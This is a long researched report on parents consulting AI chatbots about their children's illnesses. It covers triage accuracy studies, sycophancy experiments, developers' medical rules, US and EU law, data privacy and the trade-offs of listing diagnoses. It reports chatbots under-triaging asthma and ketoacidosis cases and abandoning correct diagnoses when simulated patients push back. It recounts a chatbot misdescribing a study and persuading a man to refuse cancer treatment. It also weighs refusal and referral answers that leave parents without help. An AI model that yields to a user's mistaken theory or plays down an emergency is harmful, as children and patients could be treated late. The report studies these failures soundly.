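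The "more than half" figure, 51.6%, comes from only four scenarios, the ones for which the emergency department was the only acceptable answer. Each had 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64. Two of the scenarios described an asthma attack and accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other two described diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

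Under the original prompt, the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared that prompt with a version rewritten in a patient's own words, which six models answered either freely or with a single letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then matched each free answer to a letter, and they sometimes disagreed.

| Scenario | Original prompt: sent to emergency department | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
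|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with laboratory results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The free answers look worst because the scale had no letter for same-day care. All the free answers that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, but the judges recorded them as "within 24–48 hours". For DKA with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the models' answers rated 20 as safe, and doubted that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences, needed the emergency department.

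The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses an emergency in ordinary use. The repeat doesn't prove the models are safe either. Each format produced a new answer, so some of the difference may come from worse advice and some from the scoring. The same team had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation fixed the triage problem, but withdrew that claim when the fuller test didn't support it.

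The scenarios without measurements are more concerning for parents, who usually have only the child's symptoms and perhaps a thermometer to go on. The free answers were in the acceptable range for 84.7% of scenarios with test results or vital signs, but for only 72.6% of those with symptoms alone. The models mostly erred towards too much care when they had measurements, but slightly more often towards too little when they didn't.

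DKA is a good example because it is often how a family first learns that a child has type 1 diabetes. The patient in the scenario already had a diagnosis and might own a glucose meter, but parents of a newly ill child almost never own one. For them, the important part of the advice is the last clause, which says to go to hospital if they can't check. "Be seen today" is also less helpful at eleven at night, when the only place open may be the emergency department.

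*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a much lower rate of under-triage for psychiatric emergencies, 5.5% of 415 answers. In all the under-triaged cases, the chatbots advised seeking assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised severe deterioration but chose the lower level of urgency because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm, which should particularly worry parents of teenagers.

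### Do parents trust a chatbot too much?

Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues studied parents in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Pediatric Psychology*. The Independent's *Parents are putting more trust into ChatGPT than actual doctors, study finds* reports that the sample was 116 parents aged 18 to 65. They rated health texts written either by an expert or by ChatGPT, which was given prompts the researchers had engineered. According to Lynch (2024), in *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children’s health care information*, the parents didn't know who had written the texts.

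Where the ratings differed, parents found ChatGPT's text more trustworthy and accurate, and said they would be more likely to rely on it. The ratings don't measure how often parents could have identified ChatGPT's text if asked.

The Independent's headline overstates this result. The parents compared unlabelled texts and never had to choose between a chatbot and a doctor they knew. Parents in the Verasight survey were far more likely to turn first to a doctor than to a chatbot. The Kansas result is better evidence of how well an early ChatGPT could write than of whom parents would ask. It still matters for second opinions, because a parent who can't assess the medical content may judge it by the writing, and the chatbot's may well be clearer than a letter from a rushed doctor.

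People can also trust chatbots after getting poor results with them. In the Oxford experiment, participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes. One participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

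### Chatbots that give in

Chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because chatbots are trained to give answers people like, and people often like agreement. If a parent has a mistaken theory about her child's illness, a chatbot may therefore agree with it.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three messages without adding any symptoms. On average, the tested model moved the patient's diagnosis to first place in 23.2% of conversations, and in another 19.5% it switched its first choice to a diagnosis the patient hadn't suggested. When the patient's diagnosis was close to the correct one, the models adopted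 it in 32.1% of conversations.

The researchers gave the simulated patients different ways of arguing. One was anxious and quoted things read online, another cited a different chatbot, and a third wanted to avoid a frightening diagnosis. Models adopted these patients' beliefs in 12.6% to 21.9% of conversations on average. The fourth claimed to have a rare disease and said doctors had long dismissed them, and the models adopted that patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations.

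Many parents of undiagnosed children would sound like the fourth patient, and so would Hofmann. The simulated patients were wrong by design, but a real parent may be right. A long history of failed appointments does make an unusual disease more likely, but it is very weak evidence about which one the child has. A good answer to such a parent would give more weight to rare diseases in general without favoring the one she names.

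Even when the patient disagreed without suggesting another diagnosis, the models replaced their first choice in 65.0% of conversations. So a parent who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a different diagnosis has learned little about her child. Hofmann's habit of asking the same question several ways is a better check, as long as the wording doesn't reveal which answer the parent wants.

The two current consumer models in the study did better than most of the others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a wrong diagnosis that was close to the correct one in 10.7% of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. They changed their first diagnosis for any reason much more often, in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations respectively. Some of those changes would have been improvements, since the models' first answers to the harder cases were often wrong. The exam-style cases are a clearer guide.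 In those cases, each model's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points under pressure from a close but wrong suggestion.

These figures have two large caveats for parents. Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote every case in the first person and excluded patients under 12, so no conversation involved a parent describing a young child. They also used a simulated patient, a method that had failed to predict real people's results in the Oxford experiment. In addition, they kept the models' extended reasoning off, and it isn't clear whether turning it on would help.

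The medical question may affect sycophancy more than the choice of model does. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared how much sycophancy varied across 500 questions and across models. In conversations of several turns, a question that was one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had about 16 times the odds of a sycophantic answer. The equivalent figure for models was 5.6. A chatbot that avoids sycophancy about antibiotics for a cold could still be sycophantic about a rare disease. Grounding, which usually means making the model answer from supplied evidence, reduced sycophancy.

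### How one conversation goes wrong

In an invented case, a six-year-old girl has had stomach aches for three weeks, is tired and has lost weight. She is also drinking more than usual and has started wetting the bed again. Her mother's cousin has coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, and the mother suspects her daughter has it too.

She types in the stomach aches, the tiredness, the weight loss and the cousin. She leaves out the thirst, which she puts down to hot weather, and the new bedwetting, which she puts down to a new school. Both are red flags for type 1 diabetes. Without meaning to, she has reported only the facts that fit her theory.

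Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "Could this be coeliac disease?" It could, so the chatbot says yes and writes mostly about coeliac disease. Leading questions like this are common in real conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined a random sample of 75 messages from people seeking treatment advice and found that many asked whether a particular drug would work rather than which drug would be best. In the Oxford transcripts, questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" limited the answers in the same way.

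Suppose the chatbot does mention diabetes further down and suggests seeing a doctor this week. The mother replies that the doctor brushed her off last time and that she is sure it's coeliac disease. She has added no symptoms, but the chatbot may now rank coeliac disease higher and drop diabetes. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, most changes of diagnosis came after the first objection.

The chatbot's answer is largely the mother's own theory with medical detail added, so she still has only one opinion, though she now feels she has two. Telling her that chatbots flatter people might not help much. In a 2026 experiment cited by Manoranjan and colleagues, such warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

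A mother who suspects coeliac disease takes gluten out of her daughter's diet and waits to see whether it helps. If the girl has diabetes, she could develop diabetic ketoacidosis within days. Even if the mother is right, a blood test for coeliac disease can come back falsely normal once a child has stopped eating gluten.

The same conversation could instead lead her to demand a coeliac test from the doctor, and a conversation that goes wrong is usually less dangerous when it ends in an appointment. A girl with ordinary stomach aches would have a blood test, some worry and perhaps more tests. For the girl with diabetes, it might be a lucky mistake, since a doctor who sees a tired child losing weight is likely to ask how much she drinks.

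The chatbot could also have prevented all this by asking one question about thirst or urination. In the Sydney experiment, 37% of the free answers included at least one direct question to the patient. However, the evidence for each step above comes from different people and different models, and none of these studies followed a family from the first message to the consulting room. It is therefore unknown how often a real conversation goes through every step.

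### Has a chatbot's advice harmed a child?

The clearest documented case of harm involves an adult. Manoranjan and colleagues retell a *New York Times* report about Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot wrongly persuaded him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse, so he refused the treatment. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused. By the time he agreed to treatment it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

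This story needs to be read with the same caution as the success stories. The public learned of it from a grieving family, and nobody can know how long Riley would have lived with earlier treatment. But the son's evidence was about as good as a layperson could get, and it didn't change his father's mind in time.

There are few well-documented cases of a child being harmed or treated late after a chatbot's diagnostic advice, and none of the studies above describes one. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry for the study with the 83% error rate, but that study was a test on published cases in which no child took part.

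Even if harm occurs, few people are likely to report it. A mother whose child recovers after a correct diagnosis may want to tell everyone, but one who waited too long on a chatbot's advice has good reason to keep quiet. The doctor sees only that the child came in late, as children did before chatbots existed. Most of these children will also recover, so nobody investigates the delay.

More invented numbers show how much harm could go unnoticed. Suppose that parents ask a chatbot about a million new symptoms, that one child in 200 needs emergency care, that the chatbot under-triages 17% of those children, and that a third of those children's parents follow its advice. About 280 children would get to hospital late. They would be spread over hundreds of hospitals, so few doctors would see more than one.

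Successes rarely make the news either, such as when a chatbot tells a hesitant parent to go to hospital. Emergency departments could begin to count both successes and failures by asking every parent whether they had consulted a chatbot and, if so, whether its answer made them come in earlier or later.

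## What do developers, doctors' bodies and regulators say a chatbot may tell a parent?

OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to explain a symptom and name conditions that could cause it, but not to tell users which one they have. Anthropic's and Google's rules are less precise about this limit. None of the three companies has a separate rule for parents asking about a child, so these questions fall under the same rules as questions about a user's own health.

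### Information, possible diagnoses and a diagnosis

Suppose a father writes that his three-year-old had a cold last week and is now limping. A chatbot could give him information, for instance that a limp can come from the foot, knee or hip. It could also name possible diagnoses, such as transient synovitis, a short-lived inflammation of the hip that often follows a cold, and septic arthritis, a joint infection that needs urgent treatment. Or it could give a diagnosis by telling him that his son has transient synovitis.

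That diagnosis may well be right, because transient synovitis is a common cause of a limp at that age. But a father who believes it has little reason to keep checking for a fever. A father who reads the list instead learns that something more dangerous can look similar. In practice, a diagnosis and a list aren't sharply distinct, since a list with its first entry marked "by far the most likely" is nearly a diagnosis.

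### OpenAI's rules for users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* are rules for the people who use its products, and the company has separate rules for how its models should behave. The version of the policies that took effect on 29 October 2025 banned "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many people on X and LinkedIn confused the two sets of rules and thought ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions.

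Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied on X that this was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*). In its log, OpenAI described the update as a move to one set of policies for all its products (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*).

Lawyers saw the clause mainly as protection for OpenAI. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, says that people could still ask ChatGPT for medical advice and that the revisions were an attempt to limit liability for the answers. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, says people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer,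 your doctor, or your financial adviser".

OpenAI has since made the clause clearer. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people individual advice that requires a licence, without properly involving a licensed professional. It also bans suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials, and automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. A parent who reads an answer and then decides what to do is not automating an action.

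A start-up selling parents a paediatric second-opinion app built on an OpenAI model would therefore need to involve a licensed professional, but a parent who asks ChatGPT directly would not, even though the model and the answer might be identical.

### OpenAI's rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. For medical, legal and financial questions, the October 2025 version says the model should inform the user "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". The model should also add a short disclaimer, recommend qualified help, or both.

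OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who gets dizzy when standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer is that this is "typically the result of orthostatic hypotension", a sudden drop in blood pressure. It also lists common causes and explains when to see a doctor. The answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. Both answers name the same condition, so OpenAI objects to the second answer's certainty and to what it leaves out.

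Refusing to engage also breaks the rule. In a parallel example where a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, OpenAI rejects an answer that only disclaims any licence to advise and lists general considerations. By the same reasoning, a model that told the father of the limping boy only to ask a paediatrician would give a poor answer.

In *A plea to the LLM labs*, the blogger tangent calls it "patently unethical" to train models never to make diagnoses, arguing that this only makes their answers worse. OpenAI's written rule is less strict than such a ban, since it lets the model name the most likely cause.

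OpenAI gives the rule "developer" authority, which means that a company building a product on the model can override it but a user can't. A hospital could let the model speak more definitely to its own doctors, while a parent who writes "skip the caveats and just tell me" should still get a hedged answer. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that models follow such rules less reliably when users press them.

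A different rule applies to emergencies, and neither developers nor users can override it. The model should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it recognises a dangerous situation. If a mother asks about coeliac disease and mentions that her daughter is now drowsy and breathing deeply and fast, the model ought to warn her that this may be an emergency without waiting for her to ask.

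OpenAI is stricter about mental health, where it instructs the model to avoid "providing diagnoses" and makes no exception for likely causes. A parent who asks whether a withdrawn 14-year-old is depressed might therefore get a vaguer answer than one who asks about a limp. OpenAI may not have intended this, because the examples in the mental health guidance all involve users describing their own distress.

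OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The summaries of these updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the medical rule, although both updates included minor edits. The August update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when a parent's theory is mistaken.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach, but checking whether the models follow it takes separate evidence. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study, not yet peer reviewed, that put 500 health questions to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the answers from 2025 models included a warning that the model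 wasn't qualified to give medical guidance. But the researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a warning, and OpenAI does, so an answer that the study recorded as having no warning could still comply with the Model Spec.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT, where users can connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and follow patterns over time.

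ChatGPT Health also makes a second opinion much easier to ask for. Hofmann had to collect Alex's records from eight electronic systems before she could ask ChatGPT about them. The new product can combine lab results, visit summaries and clinical history for users in the United States, and it accepts uploaded files. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the model would refuse to discuss what the records might mean.

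OpenAI says more than 260 physicians helped to develop ChatGPT Health and commented on model outputs over 600,000 times. The company tests the underlying model with HealthBench, a set of health conversations that it scores against criteria written by physicians, including whether the answer tells people to seek care when they should. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI also wants models answering health questions to recognise when they need more context, explain uncertainty without overstating their confidence, and help people understand when to seek care. ChatGPT Health did badly on that last aim in the Mount Sinai test.

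OpenAI wrote its announcement of ChatGPT Health for adults managing their own health, and it doesn't mention children or describe separate profiles for family members. ChatGPT Health remembers earlier health conversations, so a mother who asks about herself and two children might need to check whose history an answer is based on.

Teenagers can have their own accounts. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* warns that some healthcare providers may not let teenagers connect their own records, or may require a parent's permission. The warning doesn't cover a parent who asks about a toddler.

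### Anthropic and Google

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation. It also says that needless caveats and refusals have real downsides and are not a safe default. The constitution has no rule on diagnosis as detailed as OpenAI's dizziness example, so Claude has to judge how far to go in discussing a diagnosis.

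Anthropic's usage policy is more cautious. The version that took effect in September 2025 classes medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses. A business that offers consumers such advice through Claude must have a qualified professional review it first and disclose that it uses AI. General wellness advice, for example on sleep or nutrition, is exempt. As with OpenAI, the duty falls on the business, not on a parent who asks for advice.

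Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are mainly about accuracy. Gemini should not produce medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. That would rule out telling a parent that a vaccine caused a child's autism. The rule is little help with an undiagnosed illness, because medical consensus doesn't establish what that particular child has. Both a list of possibilities and a confident wrong guess could be consistent with it. Google also tells users not to rely on its generative AI for medical advice.

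### Doctors' bodies and the case for AI second opinions

The American Medical Association's delegates voted in June 2023 to work with the US government to protect patients from false or misleading medical advice generated by AI. They also encouraged doctors to talk to patients about the benefits and risks of tools such as ChatGPT. A paediatrician who follows that advice would read and discuss a chatbot printout that a parent brings in.

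The World Health Organization was also open to the practice in its January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data. It listed patients investigating symptoms and treatments themselves among the main uses in health care, and warned that such models can produce false or incomplete statements.

The American Academy of Pediatrics has for years offered parents a symptom checker on its website, HealthyChildren.org. A parent chooses a symptom, such as cough or fever, and reads which signs call for an ambulance, a doctor's visit that day or care at home. Because the tool focuses on urgency, it suits a parent with a newly ill child much better than one whose child has been ill for years. It shows that paediatricians already accept software that advises parents directly when doctors have written the advice, although it isn't a policy on chatbots.

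Adam Rodman, a doctor at a Boston teaching hospital, and Raj Manrai, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, are more enthusiastic about patients asking a model themselves. Rodman was one of the three researchers who tested GPT-4 on the NEJM hospital cases. Writing in the health news outlet STAT, he and Manrai cite the tethered cord case as a reason to think these models could bring patients real value.

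Most of their argument concerns how often doctors are wrong. They cite an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. They also cite a study that found diagnostic errors in 23% of hospital patients whose condition worsened until they needed intensive care. They add that about 15 diseases, many of them common, account for half of the serious harm.

These figures strongly support second opinions in general. How much a chatbot would help depends on how many of the errors it caught and how many it added, which the figures don't measure. They also apply poorly to children. Heart disease and breast cancer, the two common diseases that Manrai and Rodman give as examples, mostly affect adults, while a missed diagnosis in a child is more likely to be an infection or a rare genetic disorder.

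### How US and EU law treat a chatbot's advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The exemption applies only if the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely on the software alone. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers, including parents, doesn't qualify. The developers' rules don't name a group that includes parents.

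| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Gives a clinician recommendations whose basis the clinician can review | Not a medical device, if it meets the law's other conditions |
| Turns a patient's checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| Gives a patient or caregiver a specific diagnosis | Generally a medical device |

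The FDA therefore draws the line in about the same place as OpenAI. But it wrote its symptom-checklist policy for much simpler programs. A chatbot that reads a child's genetic report and ranks rare diseases does far more than a checklist of common symptoms, and it's unclear whether the FDA would treat it as leniently.

These questions mostly don't arise for a general-purpose chatbot because its legal status depends on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis therefore matters legally, as well as informing users. But the FDA can also consider a company's advertising, and OpenAI has published stories about patients who used ChatGPT in the process of getting a diagnosis. A regulator could cite those stories to argue that diagnosis is an intended use.

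Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT told him to "Wait it out" when he had a pulmonary embolism, a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He argues that a doctor who gave similar advice could face a malpractice claim. The case concerns an adult and his claim is still an allegation, but a ruling could affect what developers let their models tell parents about how urgently a child needs care.

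Whether the European Union's medical-device law covers a chatbot also depends on the purpose its maker states, including in promotional material. If that purpose is to provide information for diagnostic decisions, an independent body must usually assess the software before it is sold. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, AI that needs such an assessment as a medical device also counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties on data, documentation and human oversight. The Act separately lists AI intended for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose normally falls outside the medical-device and high-risk rules, but its provider must still make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties.

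OpenAI did not initially launch ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It gave no reason in the announcement, but medical-device law and data-protection law are plausible reasons. Parents in those countries could still put their children's health records into ordinary ChatGPT, which has fewer privacy protections.

### What happens to a child's records after the upload?

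*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub for personal health data* (Goldman, 2026) describes the product's commercial side. A family's medical records are valuable to the company that holds them, and parents have to rely largely on the company's promises about what it will do with them.

OpenAI promises not to use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models, the large models behind its products. It stores Health conversations and files separately from the user's other chats, and does not carry health information from them into those chats. Users can disconnect their medical records at any time and can delete chats, which OpenAI says it can remove from its systems within 30 days.

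Ordinary ChatGPT offers weaker privacy protection. OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts for training unless the user opts out in the settings. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, and the order stood for several months.

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms let it keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and normally for 30 days otherwise. Google warned Gemini users that human reviewers might read some chats and that it could keep those for up to three years, even after the user deleted them.

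The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, usually doesn't cover what parents share with consumer chatbots, because it binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital must protect a child's MRI report under HIPAA, but the law generally doesn't protect a copy that a parent gives to a chatbot. US regulators can still use consumer-protection law against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states have their own health-privacy laws. EU law gives health data special protection whoever holds it, including a chatbot company.

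The US law on children's online privacy, COPPA, leaves a similar gap because it covers information that companies collect online from children under 13, not what a parent types about a child. OpenAI goes further for organisations that use its models to build services for minors. Its *Under 18 API Guidance* tells them not to process "any personal data of children under 13" without first setting up zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store the requests or the answers. A parent who pastes a six-year-old's records into ChatGPT leaves a copy with OpenAI until she deletes the chat, whereas a paediatric app that follows the guidance would leave none.

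A parent can reduce the risk by removing the child's name, address and hospital number, which aren't needed for a diagnosis. The child's age and sex need to stay, because the model can't interpret most symptoms or test results without them. A raw genetic file is much harder to make anonymous, because the sequence itself can identify the child and also reveals information about relatives.

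## How much of a possible diagnosis should a chatbot give?

When a parent asks what is wrong with her child, a developer could have the chatbot respond in one of four ways. It could decline and refer her to a doctor, give general information without naming conditions for this child, list possible diagnoses with reasons and the test that would confirm or rule out each, or state the single most likely diagnosis. OpenAI's rules for its models fall somewhere between a list and a single diagnosis. For a child who has been ill for years without an explanation, a list is probably the best of the four. A list does much worse when the child's disease is very rare among the children whose parents ask, when no test can settle the question, or when the child is acutely ill.

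### Four answers to the same mother

Suppose a mother writes that her six-year-old son has had back pain and constipation for two years and tires quickly on walks, and that three doctors have found nothing wrong. The replies below are invented.

| Answer policy | What the mother would read |
|---|---|
| Decline and refer | "I can't assess your son. Please talk to his paediatrician." |
| General information | How doctors investigate back pain in children, and which signs need urgent care |
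| List with reasons and tests | Ordinary constipation (examination and a trial of treatment), coeliac disease (blood test), an underactive thyroid (blood test) and tethered cord syndrome (MRI of the lower spine), with the symptoms that suggest each |
| Likeliest diagnosis | "Your son most likely has ordinary constipation, which can also cause back pain." |

Declining to name a disease is the safest rule for the developer because it avoids naming the wrong one, and a doctor can examine the boy. But this mother has already seen three doctors. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) analysed the EURORDIS survey of people with rare diseases and found that, on average, patients first saw a doctor about five months after their symptoms began, then waited another 4.3 years for a diagnosis. Telling people to see a doctor would therefore shorten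 only a small part of the wait.

Patients whose doctors referred them to a specialist centre got a diagnosis sooner, after 4.3 years on average compared with 5.4 for the others, so a defender of this policy could argue that the chatbot should send her to one instead. But somebody has to choose the kind of specialist, and that choice already involves a guess about the disease, because a rheumatologist and a neurosurgeon would look for different things in this boy.

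General information suits nearly everyone who asks. It can teach a mother how to record symptoms and when to worry, without fixing her mind on one disease. But it doesn't link her son's symptoms to a possible cause, which is what she asked for. Leaving that to a doctor would make sense if she were going to wait for the doctor, but she is more likely to look up the causes of constipation and match them to his symptoms herself. People in the Oxford experiment chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than at random.

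The same experiment gives the best argument for stating a single diagnosis. A parent is less likely to overlook a correct diagnosis when it is the only one given, and the Barcelona results suggest that a model's first choice would often be right. But when several doctors have already seen a child, the likeliest diagnosis is often a common one that they have considered. This mother has probably heard "constipation" three times. If her son has something that the doctors missed, it will usually be further down the chatbot's list. The chatbot could say that constipation is only 60% likely, but then she will want to know about the other 40%, and to answer honestly it would have to list other possibilities.

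She can take a list to an appointment for the doctor to check. If the list includes reasons, a paediatrician can see that coeliac disease is there because of the tiredness and constipation, and order a blood test. Gilmer wants chatbots to mention everything for much the same reason. The serious objection is that most entries on any list are wrong, and each wrong entry can lead a family to pursue a disease the child doesn't have. Supporters can reply that a test will usually rule the disease out, but the strength of that reply depends on the disease and on how much harm the errors do.

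### What a missed diagnosis costs

In the EURORDIS survey, people whose illness began between the ages of two and nine waited an average of 8.8 years for a diagnosis, and those whose illness began between ten and 19 waited 10.4 years. A minority with very long waits pulls these averages up, and the medians are 2.0 and 5.3 years. Many of these patients are now adults who fell ill before modern genetic testing, so a child who falls ill today may well wait less. But the analysis includes only people who eventually got a diagnosis.

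Of the patients, 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which Faye and colleagues defined broadly enough to include doctors not taking the symptoms seriously or thinking they were psychological. Of the misdiagnosed patients, 68% said the mistake delayed the right care, and 52% said it led to inappropriate care. *ZebraMap*, a paper on collecting rare-disease data, cites an Australian study in which only 27% of children with rare diseases first received a wrong diagnosis. A narrower definition may explain some of the difference.

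A diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment. Only 49% of the European respondents said their access to suitable care had improved afterward. More, 59%, said they better understood how the disease would progress, which can matter a great deal to a family but won't relieve a child's pain.

Time does matter with tethered cord syndrome. In a lecture on the medical video site GlobalCastMD, a neurosurgeon at Cincinnati Children's hospital explains that growth stretches the tethered spinal cord, which reduces its blood supply and deprives the nerve cells of energy. In severe cases the damage becomes irreversible. MedLink's *Tethered spinal cord*, an article for neurologists, also warns of permanent disability if doctors don't find and correct the problem early.

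### What a wrong suggestion costs

A wrong suggestion of coeliac disease leads to an appointment, a blood test and a few weeks of worry. The tests for tethered cord are more burdensome. According to *Tethered spinal cord syndrome*, a page for parents from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, young children may need sedation to keep still for an MRI. A child may also have a bladder test, in which staff pass a small tube through the urethra to measure the pressure as the bladder fills.

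Sedation is fairly safe. The *Chinese Society of Pediatric Anesthesiology Guideline for Pediatric Sedation (2025)* cites a study of 5,800 children sedated for MRI and other tests, of whom 2.72% had a complication, often nausea or vomiting, and 0.03% died. Another analysis in the guideline found 75 serious events among 139,142 sedations, or about one in 1,900. *Four-year review of safe and effective procedural sedation* found no severe events in 13,517 sedations of newborns and young infants. Some sedated children are already very ill, so the risk for an otherwise healthy six-year-old is probably at the low end of these rates.

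Suggestions of tethered cord will usually be wrong, because healthy children have many of the same signs. The Cincinnati surgeon says constipation and toe walking are among the most common complaints of children with tethered cords, but are also extremely common in children generally. About 3% of normal newborns have a mark such as a harmless dimple over the lower spine. Such a mark is still a useful clue, because more than 80% of children with a malformed lower spine have at least one.

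*A systematic review and meta-analysis of minimally invasive surgery in children* (Xu, He and Wang) cites a study of 5,499 Turkish schoolchildren, in which 422 wet the bed and about six (0.1% of all the children) had tethered cord syndrome. Even if all six wet the bed, more than 98% of the bed-wetters didn't have the syndrome. A chatbot that mentioned tethered cord to every parent who asked about bedwetting would nearly always be naming a condition the child didn't have.

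### When surgeons disagree

Surgeons largely agree about the ordinary form of tethered cord. An MRI shows that the spinal cord ends too low, or that the filum terminale, the thread of tissue anchoring it to the base of the spine, is thick or fatty. If the child has symptoms, surgeons usually recommend cutting the filum or freeing the cord from whatever else holds it. Gilmer could see the tethered cord on Alex's scan, so Alex was not one of the disputed cases.

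The dispute is about children who have the symptoms but whose scans look normal. Surgeons call this occult tethered cord syndrome, and some operate on it. *Occult filum terminale syndrome* (Nazar, Casale and colleagues) describes 32 such children, 97% of whom saw their symptoms ease by more than half after surgery. The Chiari Institute, a clinic, reported that 93% of the 74 children it operated on improved, according to Conquer Chiari's *TCI Results On Chiari & Tethered Cord Surgery* (2009). *A critical analysis of surgery for occult tethered cord syndrome* (Michael, Garton and colleagues, 2021) reviews 17 papers, and in all but one of them more than half the patients improved.

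There is also a physical explanation for how a normal-looking filum could do harm. The Ehlers-Danlos Society (2022) describes research led by the neurosurgeon Petra Klinge on people with Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders. Her team found collagen abnormalities in the filum that don't show on an MRI and could make it transmit more strain to the cord. If surgeons like Klinge are right, surgeons who wait for a visible abnormality are leaving some children in pain while their bladders get worse.

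Sceptics point out that almost none of these studies had a comparison group. Incontinence and back pain come and go, and a family that has been through an operation hopes to see a difference. The Cincinnati surgeon quotes James Drake, a neurosurgeon in Toronto, as saying that in many alleged cases surgery "might almost be regarded as an alternative therapy", alongside acupuncture and cupping. *Diagnosis and treatment of Chiari malformation type 1 in children*, an international consensus document, reports that over 80% of its experts questioned whether the occult form exists.

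The only completed randomised trial did little to settle the disagreement. AAPM&R, the American professional body for rehabilitation doctors, reports that the trial found no difference between surgery and medical treatment but was too small to detect one reliably. It also included only severely affected children who had been ill for about five years. Xu and colleagues report that the researchers took eight years to recruit 21 patients.

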